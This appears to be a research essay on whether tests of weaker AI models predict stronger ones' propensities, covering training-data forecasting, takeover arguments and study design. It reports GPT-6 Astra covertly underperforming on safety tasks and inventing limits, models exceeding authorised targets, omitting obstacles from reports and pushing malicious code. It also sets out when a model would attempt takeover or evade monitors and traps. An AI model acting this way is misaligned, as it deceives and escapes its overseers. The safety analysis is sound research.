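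A law also needs a scale on which to place successive models. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* offers rubrics for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism, each with levels from −3 to +3. It releases the instruments but does not yet use them to measure any model. The instruments are still rough. A second model judged which levels of the propensity would lead to the right answer on each finished test question. Its range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

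Even the direction of a trend can depend on the test. The table compares Sol and Astra on the supply-chain attacks and on two tests that OpenAI ran itself.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Went beyond the authorised target when a task was hard or impossible | 48% | 0% |
| Serious misalignment flags in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | about half as many as Sol |

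OpenAI built the second test after its models' attack on Hugging Face, and ran Sol without its production safeguards. At Astra's launch, OpenAI concluded that the new model was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. UK AISI's simulations suggest the opposite. Financial Express reports 0% for the earlier GPT-5.5, so supply-chain attacks appear to be rising, but there are only three data points and the 0% comes from fewer runs. The results do not contradict each other, because the tests put the models in different situations, but someone who extrapolated from one test could easily have predicted the wrong direction of change on another.

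Later versions did not follow a steady trend either. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, but fell short on staying within scope, asking permission and reporting its actions accurately. OpenAI had to trade persistence against restraint, so improving one could worsen the other. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the next pair of models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

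### Forecasting from the training data

If propensities depend so heavily on training data, it may be better to predict them from the data than from an earlier model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this, AlignmentForecastBench. It contains more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make one kind of failure more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery, deception and resisting shutdown.

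Ten of the datasets each demonstrate one failure in one field, for instance by enthusiastically approving bad business plans. Six contain only sound factual answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations, some left clean and some with 10, 25 or 50% of the examples replaced by flawed ones. To find the right answers, the team fine-tuned the models and asked each one 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, 20 times each, before and after. A failure counted as having emerged if the rise was statistically significant and also larger than

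μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the changes that the model showed after training on the six harmless datasets. The constant K differs between models, and the team chose it so that harmless training would rarely cross the line. This rule matters because any fine-tuning moves a model's answers a little.

To imitate the real problem, the researchers held out the five strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, along with nine datasets. Each of the 426 test questions therefore combined a new, stronger model with new data. The failure emerged in 95 of them, about 22%.

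Their forecaster combines four signals that are available before the model is trained:

- α, the base rate, is how often this kind of failure emerged in the other fine-tuning runs.
- γ, coherence, is how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this particular failure. One AI agent explores the dataset and writes a short report, and a second model scores it.
- B, breadth, is the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any of the failures. It correlated strongly (0.79) with the number of failures that emerged.
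- b, susceptibility, is how often the model already picks the bad answers before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

P(emerges) = σ(−1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b).

A case that is average on all four gets a probability of 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation higher, the probability rises to 48%. B is the largest of a dataset's γ scores, so the two nearly duplicate each other, and removing γ changes almost nothing. The minus sign on γ therefore doesn't mean that a coherent push towards a failure makes that failure less likely.

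The table compares methods by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Forecasting method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model predicts its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| A leading AI model predicts from a prompt | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make forecasts | 0.68 |
| A leading AI model also sees results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol receives the four signals in its prompt | 0.79 |
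| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.80 |

Given the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities were less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. In a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the regression was right 69.7% of the time. A developer could use it to decide which datasets to inspect, but couldn't rely on it to approve one.

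The fourth row is the most relevant here. The team gave three leading AI models a table showing how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. This raised the leading models' AUROC from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, though most of the gain came from one weaker model's result. So a weak model's response does help predict a stronger one's. The regression did better without any such results, which makes it more convenient for a new dataset because nobody has to fine-tune the weaker models first.

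Only the regression's fourth signal depends on the model whose behaviour is being predicted, and its effect is small and statistically fragile. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. In their training cases, the choice of dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in whether a failure emerged, the choice of model for 19% and the kind of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, plus noise. Some datasets cause failures in some models but not in others, and a forecaster that only rates datasets cannot predict these differences.

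The benchmark also shares the weaknesses of other multiple-choice tests. Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster by using it to remove harmful examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations before fine-tuning. All four models in the main comparison did better on the multiple-choice questions than they did with no filtering. But GPT-4.1 did even better when the researchers deleted the same number of conversations at random.

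The team then had another model hold long, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, and a judge rated GPT-4.1's conduct from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The average was 2.91 with the filtering and 2.95 without it, a difference well within the noise. The filtering showed no benefit in shorter conversations. The ordinary conversations probably contained too little harmful material for removing it to matter much.

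The study covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, and its strongest models are far behind the current best. A forecast for a full training pipeline would also have to account for reinforcement learning.

### What carries over to larger models

Emergent misalignment appears in models of very different sizes, but nobody has established how it changes with size. In AlignmentForecastBench, failures emerged in 24.6% of cases with the weaker models and 22.3% with the stronger ones. This similarity is only suggestive, because the two groups were trained on different datasets. Other comparisons show no consistent pattern. After learning to hack rewards, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was more misaligned than the 32-billion-parameter one. In the filtering experiment, the unfiltered conversations affected GPT-4.1 and the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron almost equally but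 barely changed Qwen3.6-27B.

The training data often makes a bigger difference than the model. Training on insecure code reliably misaligned only a few of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, but training on reckless medical advice misaligned all of them. One small model's resistance to one dataset is therefore weak evidence about how a larger model would respond, or how the same model would respond to other data. The missing experiment would train models from one family, differing only in size, on the same flawed data to a similar loss, and repeat each run with several seeds.

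Corrections for bad behaviour have carried over to larger models more reliably. In an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to invent training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents worked on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, with about half an hour of training per attempt. For each failure, the team then applied one of the best methods to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In all ten cases, the larger model still improved on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The larger models also behaved better in most of the open-ended audits.

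This is good evidence of the methods' external validity over a modest range of sizes. At 4.7 times the size, even the largest starting model would have only about 33 billion parameters. The researchers also retrained each larger model and could check the outcome, so they would easily have noticed if a method failed to transfer. Predicting an unwanted tendency is harder because the larger model isn't available to check. The researchers also chose failures that the small models already showed, so the results don't cover failures that appear only in large models.

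The same study reports a trial with models closer to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and produced a model that scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet tested every attempt on the Opus model itself, so the trial shows that a weaker model can help to correct a stronger one, not that tests on the weaker model predict the stronger one's faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that some failures may look too minor in weak models for anyone to build a test for them, but then become dangerous in their successors.

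### A fault that the earlier model did not show

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing strangely poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家, a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

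OpenAI then built a test to separate inclination from ability. The researchers took coding tasks and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that the same work looked like either safety research or research on improving capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Since the programming was the same, a lack of skill can't explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November report on these results at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

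Most of the gap did not come from open refusals. The researchers recalculated the gap each time they removed more of the suspicious runs.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also without reasoning that states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without reasoning that expresses any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

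So the poor work was associated with ethical doubts, even when Astra's reasoning contained no decision to hold back. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave a similar explanation. Safety research often involves jailbreaks or evading monitors, which resemble requests that models learn to refuse. Another researcher, Neel Nanda, objected that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Both the explanation and the objection seem right. Clumsy caution is less frightening than a plan to thwart safety research, but it does the same damage to the research if nobody notices it.

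Running the same test on Sol before Astra existed would have given false reassurance, because Sol showed no gap to extrapolate from. Other tests at launch were no better a guide, since OpenAI's overall results showed Astra keeping to its restrictions more reliably than Sol.

A more searching test of Sol might have found a tendency to hold back secretly on tasks it had doubts about. As thezvi suggests, Sol may not have recognised the ethical problems that bothered Astra. If a model has doubts about a fraction q of its tasks and secretly holds back on a fraction w of those, it holds back on q · w of all its tasks. An ordinary test can't distinguish a model that rarely has doubts from one that has them and does the work anyway. To measure w separately, researchers could raise the doubt in the prompt by pointing out that the code might help somebody evade a monitor. If Sol then secretly did worse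 work, it already had the tendency, but only a more perceptive model would act on it unprompted. If Sol refused openly or carried on as normal, the tendency was new in Astra.

Evidence from Astra's training suggests that the model developed a new tendency. IT之家 reports that the gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six points by the end. In one test, a grader used in that training scored secret underperformance more favourably than either an open refusal or finished work. OpenAI also found a fine-tuning dataset that made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions. When the researchers subtracted that dataset's effect from the finished model's weights, the gap disappeared. OpenAI acknowledges that these findings don't settle the cause. The model also became more capable during reinforcement learning, so it may have become better at noticing ethical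 problems.

The grader would have been the easiest place to find an early warning. Before training, a developer can write three responses to the same awkward request, one that does the work, one that openly declines and one that does half of it without saying so, and check which the grader scores highest. This doesn't require a stronger model. Like forecasting from the training data, it looks for the cause of a tendency in the training setup instead of waiting for a weaker model to show it.

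Testing saved versions of Astra during reinforcement learning could also have revealed the gap before release, but only if someone had thought to compare safety work with other work. UK AISI and Redwood Research were already looking for sabotage of safety research, so the idea was available. Monitoring ordinary use was a poor substitute because the difference there was so small. Astra's reasoning included an explicit decision to secretly withhold help in 0.25% of employees' safety requests and 0.11% of their capabilities requests. Even with perfect detection, an 80% chance of finding that difference would require roughly 14,000 requests of each kind.

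OpenAI had met a similar problem earlier in the year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Such tests are most useful if developers keep running them on every later model, including those that pass. OpenAI could not have known that Astra's fault was new without Sol's score on the paired coding tasks, even though that score predicted nothing about Astra.

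## What no test in advance can show

OpenAI did not foresee GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance, but once the model existed, researchers could give it paired tasks and measure the gap in its performance. They might not be able to do the same for a tendency to take control away from people. Weaker models might never show it, and testing for it in a model strong enough to succeed could be a disaster.

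### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, which they call "Before", an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. In the second, "After", a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Every experiment takes place in the first period, but its conclusion has to hold in the second. They compare the transition to a rocket launch, because engineers can run tests and simulations for years but can adjust very little after liftoff.

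Applied to early tests of propensities, the argument has three premises:

1. Some acts, such as seizing control of a developer's computers, are worth attempting only for a system that could succeed.
2. Not seeing such attempts in weaker systems therefore says little about stronger ones.
3. Nobody can safely give a system that could succeed the chance to try.

If all three are true, no test can directly show whether a system able to take control would do so. People could still learn a great deal about other faults from early experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that.

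### How well the premises hold

The first premise depends on what a model stands to lose. Suppose a successful attempt would gain it G, a failed one would cost it L, and it succeeds with probability s. An attempt is worth making if sG is greater than (1 − s)L, which means

s > L / (G + L).

If a model would lose nine times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it should wait until its chance of success exceeds 90%. But a model that its developer is about to replace has little to lose by trying. If its loss from failure (L) is a fiftieth of its gain from success (G), a 2% chance is enough. Developers replace their models every few months, so a misaligned model would often be in this position, unless it expected a later model to share its goals and was willing to wait on that model's behalf. Researchers disagree about how likely a model is to wait for this reason.

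Current models also don't seem to weigh their chances this carefully. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code, with little to gain, and failed. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, charts incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly exceeded what its user intended, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment. Clumsy attempts like these reveal a tendency long before it can do serious damage. If they stopped, that would be harder to interpret, because a model that got better at judging its chances would make fewer of them even if its inclinations had not changed.

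The second premise is about how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model has the tendency, and let c be the chance that a model with the tendency passes anyway. If models without it always pass, the probability after a pass is

pc / (pc + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 10%. If only a fifth of models with the tendency would pass, a pass lowers the probability to about 2%. If 95% of them would pass, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.5%.

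In any weak model, c is probably close to 1 for seizing control outright. It should be lower for smaller misdeeds that need less power, such as lying about finished work or secretly keeping access to a system. The abilities a takeover would require, such as hacking and persuasion, are also likely to arrive at different times, so models will have many opportunities for misdeeds of intermediate size. Good behaviour in those cases is reassuring only if the small misdeeds and the large one have the same cause.

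The third premise is too strong for current models. Whether a system could succeed depends on its surroundings as well as its ability, so researchers can put a strong model in a sealed environment and give it an apparent opportunity that is not real. The test is safe if the model cannot get out, and informative if it believes the opportunity is real. UK AISI has built settings that the models it tested could not reliably tell from real use. But a model far more capable than its testers would be better at finding flaws in the containment and signs that the opportunity is fake.

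A model would not need to be sure that an opening was fake to hold back. If it assigns probability d to the opening being fake, its estimated chance of success falls from s to (1 − d)s. A model that waits for 90% odds would therefore hold back if it thought there was more than a 10% chance of a trap, however easy the act looked. That would spoil the test, but the same suspicion would restrain the model in real use. Developers could benefit from this for as long as they could stage convincing traps and the model could not find an opening it could verify as real.

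### Small steps and accumulated errors

Some alignment researchers object to dividing AI development into before and after. They expect each model to be only slightly stronger than the last. Any increase in the propensity to act covertly would then be gradual, and people would see a series of worsening failures well before any model could take control. They also argue that an aligned model can help check its successor, which can then check the next.

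This assumes that the steps stay small compared with the checker's ability. One researcher at Anthropic worries that they won't, because progress is exponential and so the gap between successive models keeps growing. Another replied that whether the gap grows depends on the unit. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling at regular intervals, so the gap widens when measured in hours but stays constant on a logarithmic scale. Neither scale measures how often a model misses a fault in its successor, which is what matters here.

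It also assumes that faults remain visible. Suppose models can reliably hide their intentions from capability level X, and can take control only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study scheming only in models below X, even if capability rose from X to Y in small steps. The schemers they caught would also be unrepresentative, since a model that can't avoid detection may differ in other ways from one that can.

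Small errors can accumulate too. Let f be the chance that a new model has a serious fault and m the chance that its predecessor misses it. The chance that at least one fault slips through in n generations is

1 − (1 − fm)ⁿ.

With invented values of 10% for f and 20% for m, the chance is 2% in one generation, 18% in ten and 45% in thirty. The calculation treats generations as independent, so it could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A later model might find a fault that an earlier one had missed. But a misaligned model might deliberately pass a successor that shared its goals, after which m would be close to 1. It could do this without the power to take control itself, as long as people trusted it with safety research.

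Continuity is still a good reason to expect warnings, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence that warnings come. It is a weaker reason to expect that the warnings will continue up to the point where they matter most, or that developers will fix the cause. Developers train against the misbehaviour they find, and the next round of tests will look much the same whether the training removed that misbehaviour or taught the model to hide it.

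### Testing a similar gap

Another reply is to set up a harmless case today with the same structure as the dangerous one. The best-known attempt is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI first released in 2023. People will eventually have to train models whose work they can't fully judge. To study this problem, the paper replaced the people with a weak model and tested whether a strong model could learn from the weak model's flawed labels without copying the flaws.

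They first trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the student scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, the PGR is 15/30, or half. A PGR of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor.

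The team used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by widely varying margins. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when the two models were close in size. The PGR was only about 10% when the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train models to behave.

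Simple changes helped in some settings. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, the team tried the chain of checkers that the continuity argument relies on. A small model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next, and so on. This worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. The chain has some experimental support, but only on one task and with models that had no reason to deceive each other.

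Burns and colleagues acknowledge several differences between their experiment and the real problem. A future model may be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating those of a small model, because it has read so much human writing. Pretraining data also contains people's own solutions to similar tasks, which may have made the strong model's ability easier to bring out than superhuman ability would be. The team did not study the reinforcement learning that normally follows the prediction of preferences. It could calculate a PGR only because it had the correct answers, which nobody will have for work that people can't judge.

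The experiment tests whether weak supervision can bring out what a strong model knows. But a strong model that had learned its task perfectly might still choose to behave differently once its supervisors could no longer stop it. The results are therefore much more relevant to whether people can train a model they don't fully understand than to whether a model that passes every test would misbehave when it had a real opportunity.

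### Knowing the cause

A difference between the periods before and after does not by itself show that results will fail to carry over. A commenter on *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* gives the example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too. The two periods might likewise be similar in the respects that matter, and Yudkowsky and Soares's general argument can't show that they aren't.

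The example is better than it looks, because some American machines do fail in Australia. The mains voltage there is nearly twice as high, so a hairdryer made only for American sockets may burn out, while a hand-cranked coffee grinder will still work. Someone who knows how each machine works can predict this without trying either one. Comparing the two countries in general, or counting how many machines had survived other journeys, would help much less.

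In the same way, someone who understood what causes a propensity could predict it in a stronger model without relying on that model's resemblance to a weaker one. The mathematical argument about subliminal learning is an early example, and theories of how traits spread during RL are meant to allow the same kind of prediction.

A cause may also have parts that researchers can measure before the whole behaviour appears. One suggestion is to treat the probability of scheming as a product:

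P(scheming) = P(goals) · P(resistance) · P(strategy) · P(evasion).

The probability of scheming is the product of four probabilities: that a model has misaligned goals, that it resists correction, that it reasons correctly about its position, and that it can get around its safeguards. Each is conditional on the ones before it. If the first three are 0.5 and the last is 0.01, scheming occurs in about 0.1% of cases. If the last rises to 0.5, the rate becomes 50 times as high, at 6.25%. A test that counted only completed scheming would have given little warning of this increase, whereas separate tests of each condition would have shown that the first three were already common.

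This works only if the list is complete and the parts behave as expected at higher capability. Researchers can check a theory only on models that exist, and some training methods look good under light optimisation but fail under heavier optimisation. A theory that predicted such failures in advance, across several generations of models, would deserve considerable trust. Theories of RL dynamics are too new to have that record.

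### Three reasons a test can find nothing

A model can pass a test because it does not have the tendency yet, because it has the tendency but nothing in the test brings it out, or because it conceals the tendency. These explanations require different evidence, though people often treat them as one problem.

| Why the test finds nothing | Example | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The tendency does not exist yet | GPT-5.6 Sol showed no covert underperformance, which appeared during GPT-6 Astra's training | The next model's training data and rewards, and tests of saved versions during its training |
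| It has no occasion to show | Models trained partly on insecure code seem aligned until a question resembles the code | Tests that supply the missing cue or opportunity, with a control model |
| The model conceals it | A scheming model behaves well because it suspects a test | Its activations and unguarded reasoning, and tests of how well it can hide things |

If a tendency does not exist yet, neither a perfect test of today's model nor a perfect reading of its activations will find it. The useful evidence is about the process that will produce the next model. Testing has to continue during training and after release, because a model's tendencies can change.

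If a model has never been in a situation that would bring out a tendency, it isn't hiding that tendency, and even an honest model might not know how it would behave. Researchers can often create the situation in a test, but they can't when it requires giving the model real power over people who could no longer take it back. The argument that tests done before a model has power can't show what it will do afterward is strongest here, because a model that has never had such power may have had no reason to plan how to use it.

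Concealment is the only case in which the model works against the test, and evaluation awareness helps make it possible. More tests of the same kind add very little, because a model that can recognise one can probably recognise the others. But concealment takes skill, because a model has to notice when people are watching, remember what it is hiding, and keep both out of its written reasoning. Researchers can test this skill by telling a model to hide something from a monitor. A scheming model could fail on purpose, so they also need to train it on the task, which makes deliberate failure harder to keep up.

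### Why current assessments rest on capability

Developers have to decide whether to use a model before anyone has settled these questions. For now, they can rely partly on what models are unable to do, which limits harm regardless of the models' propensities. The rate of harm is the attempt rate times the success rate (h = t · s), so it can't exceed s. If at most one attempt in 1,000 could succeed, harm would follow from at most 0.1% of opportunities, even if the model tried every time.

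That protection weakens as s rises. At s = 50%, t must be below 0.2% to keep h below 0.1%. A researcher would need about 1,500 tests with no attempts to be 95% confident of that, and the model would have to behave in all of them as it would in reality.

The most detailed public assessment of this kind is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed despite the safeguards).

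METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The reassuring part of that conclusion depended on the agents' limited capability, and METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. The assessment was also limited because any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, and METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk.

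Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its first supporting claim, about capability, is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this claim partly on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour. In both cases it is inferring from similar cases, and it lists among the limitations the possibility that propensities change suddenly with scale.

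In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

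A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that the risk was low, again partly because Claude Opus 4's capabilities were limited. The models had improved greatly by the second review, but the argument still relied on what they couldn't do. This reasoning is a sound way to judge a particular model, but it gives no reason to expect the next one to be safe, and two favourable reviews should not count as a track record of good propensities.

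There are signs that the argument may not hold for much longer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If models speed up that research, capabilities could grow much more between one assessment and the next than they did before.

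Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal view, argues that uncertainty about this makes it hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that scientists have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that models may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying companies' broad safety claims and more effort producing new evidence, published in enough detail for other scientists to judge.

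## Designing larger and more realistic studies

Suppose some of a developer's training data contains reckless medical advice, and an outside team wants to know whether this makes the finished model more deceptive, even in work unrelated to medicine. Small experiments suggest that it could. Finding out whether it would after a full training pipeline takes a different kind of study, and the first step is to decide which pipeline the answer should apply to.

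### Choosing a target and what to leave out

An outside team can copy the training pipeline behind Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, because Ettinger and colleagues published every stage, whereas frontier developers keep their pipelines secret. Strictly, the result will apply only to the Olmo 3 Think pipeline.

The target also limits the choice of flaw. Insecure code is the best-known one, but Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect from it in only two open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion, so a negative result might mean only that the model was too small. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 of their open models, which makes it a more reliable choice. But the effect was stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.90 with size), so a study of Olmo may understate the risk for a frontier model.

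The team then goes through the target's features and decides which to keep.

| Feature | In the study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Reuse the published model | The flaw enters later, and this stage is by far the most expensive |
| Data mixture | Keep the original data and add the flawed answers | Training on flawed data alone tends to exaggerate its effect |
| Long documents, SFT and DPO | Keep | They could weaken the effect, and they cost less than RL |
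| Reinforcement learning | Run with and without it | It is expensive, and nobody knows which way it would push the result |
| Safety training | Add none to the published recipe | A company's own safety training is not public |
| Model size | Use 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Larger models cost too much |
| Agentic tests | Use short tasks with tools | Small models can't complete long ones |

Leaving out extra safety training is the hardest choice to defend, because that training might remove the deception, and the study would then overstate the risk. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more of their alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, so a model with more safety training might also lose more. If money is left at the end, the team should repeat one part of the study with safety training added.

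### Testing every combination

The flawed data consists of 100 million tokens of medical questions with confident, harmful answers, which another language model can write. The same text goes into every run, and the team varies three things:

- **Stage.** The text goes into either midtraining or SFT. Olmo 3's midtraining already includes instructions, so questions and answers fit into both.
- **Dilution.** The text is either spread through the whole stage or packed into the middle tenth of it, where it is ten times as concentrated. Using the middle keeps the text's average position the same, so the comparison doesn't confuse dilution with recency.
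- **Later RL.** Training either stops after DPO or continues through RL.

A factorial design tests every combination of such choices. Three choices with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and three random seeds for each make 24 runs. Every comparison uses all 24 runs. To find the effect of RL, for example, the team compares the 12 runs with RL to the 12 without it. If the team instead changed one choice at a time from a common baseline, the 24 runs would be split among four conditions, and each comparison would be between six runs with the change and six baseline runs.

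Testing every combination also reveals interactions. The figures in this invented example are percentage-point increases in deception compared with harmless data, averaged over three seeds.

| Stage | Flawed text | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | Spread out | 2 | 1 |
| Midtraining | Packed | 4 | 3 |
| SFT | Spread out | 6 | 2 |
| SFT | Packed | 16 | 4 |

On average, RL lowers the increase from 7 points to 2.5. The reduction is 8 points when the flawed text was in SFT, but only 1 point when it was in midtraining. A team that tested RL only after SFT would conclude that RL largely solves the problem.

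### Controls and tests

Each run needs a control run with the same seed and medical questions but sound answers. The result for each pair is the difference in deception between the two models. Comparing the flawed model with the original Olmo instead would mix the effect of the flawed answers with side effects of the extra training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made every model tested substantially more harmful, even when the data was Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. The sound answers should also match the flawed ones in length and format, because Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length alone can produce a misleading result.

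As a second control, the team runs a small experiment of the usual kind by fine-tuning the finished Olmo model on the flawed answers alone. If this doesn't make the model deceptive, a negative result from the full pipeline means little. If it does, the team can measure how much of the effect the pipeline removes.

In the main test, the model might clean up a data file with a script that fails halfway, and a grader would check whether its report admits the failure. Some versions should include medical details, in case the deception appears only with cues from the training data. The team should score coherence separately, because a grader can mistake a garbled report for a dishonest one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, found that coherence fell in all eight.

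Researchers need to test the models before and after the training stage that contains the flawed data, after DPO, and at several points during RL. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show that a single early test can be misleading. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to hack without concluding that it was bad. The documents seemed to work, since the model defended the belief in debates and judged its own hacks more favourably. But after it learned to hack during RL, it was more misaligned than models that were not trained on the documents.

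The team should choose which saved models to test before it sees any results. In a UK AI Security Institute study of reward hacking, Golechha and colleagues picked most of their saved models by hand from points just after hacking had peaked. That is reasonable in exploratory work, but it could inflate an estimate of how common a behaviour is.

### Three sizes and a written prediction

Two model sizes can't show whether a trend is straight or curved, so the study needs at least three. Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and neither way of adding a third is ideal. The earlier OLMo 2 has a 1-billion-parameter version, but it was trained with an older recipe. The team could instead train its own 1-billion-parameter model. *LinMix* (2026) reports that training one on 32 billion tokens took only 233 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour),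 but such a model would be trained on less than 1% as much text as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo.

Models of different sizes can serve different purposes. In their work on predicting loss, Lourie and colleagues used their smallest models to fit a trend, medium ones to check it, and the largest for the final test. Here, the 1-billion-parameter model would be used to find mistakes in the set-up, the 7-billion model would go through every combination in the factorial plan, and the 32-billion model would go through one.

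Before training the largest model, the team publishes a prediction, such as an increase of 3 to 9 points at the end of RL, along with the questions, the grader and the result that would count as a failure. König and colleagues point out that small models alone can't establish external validity, so the study tests it by comparing the prediction with the largest model's result. If the prediction fails, the team has learned that the 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to this behaviour in the largest model, which is also worth publishing.

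### Why the training run is the unit

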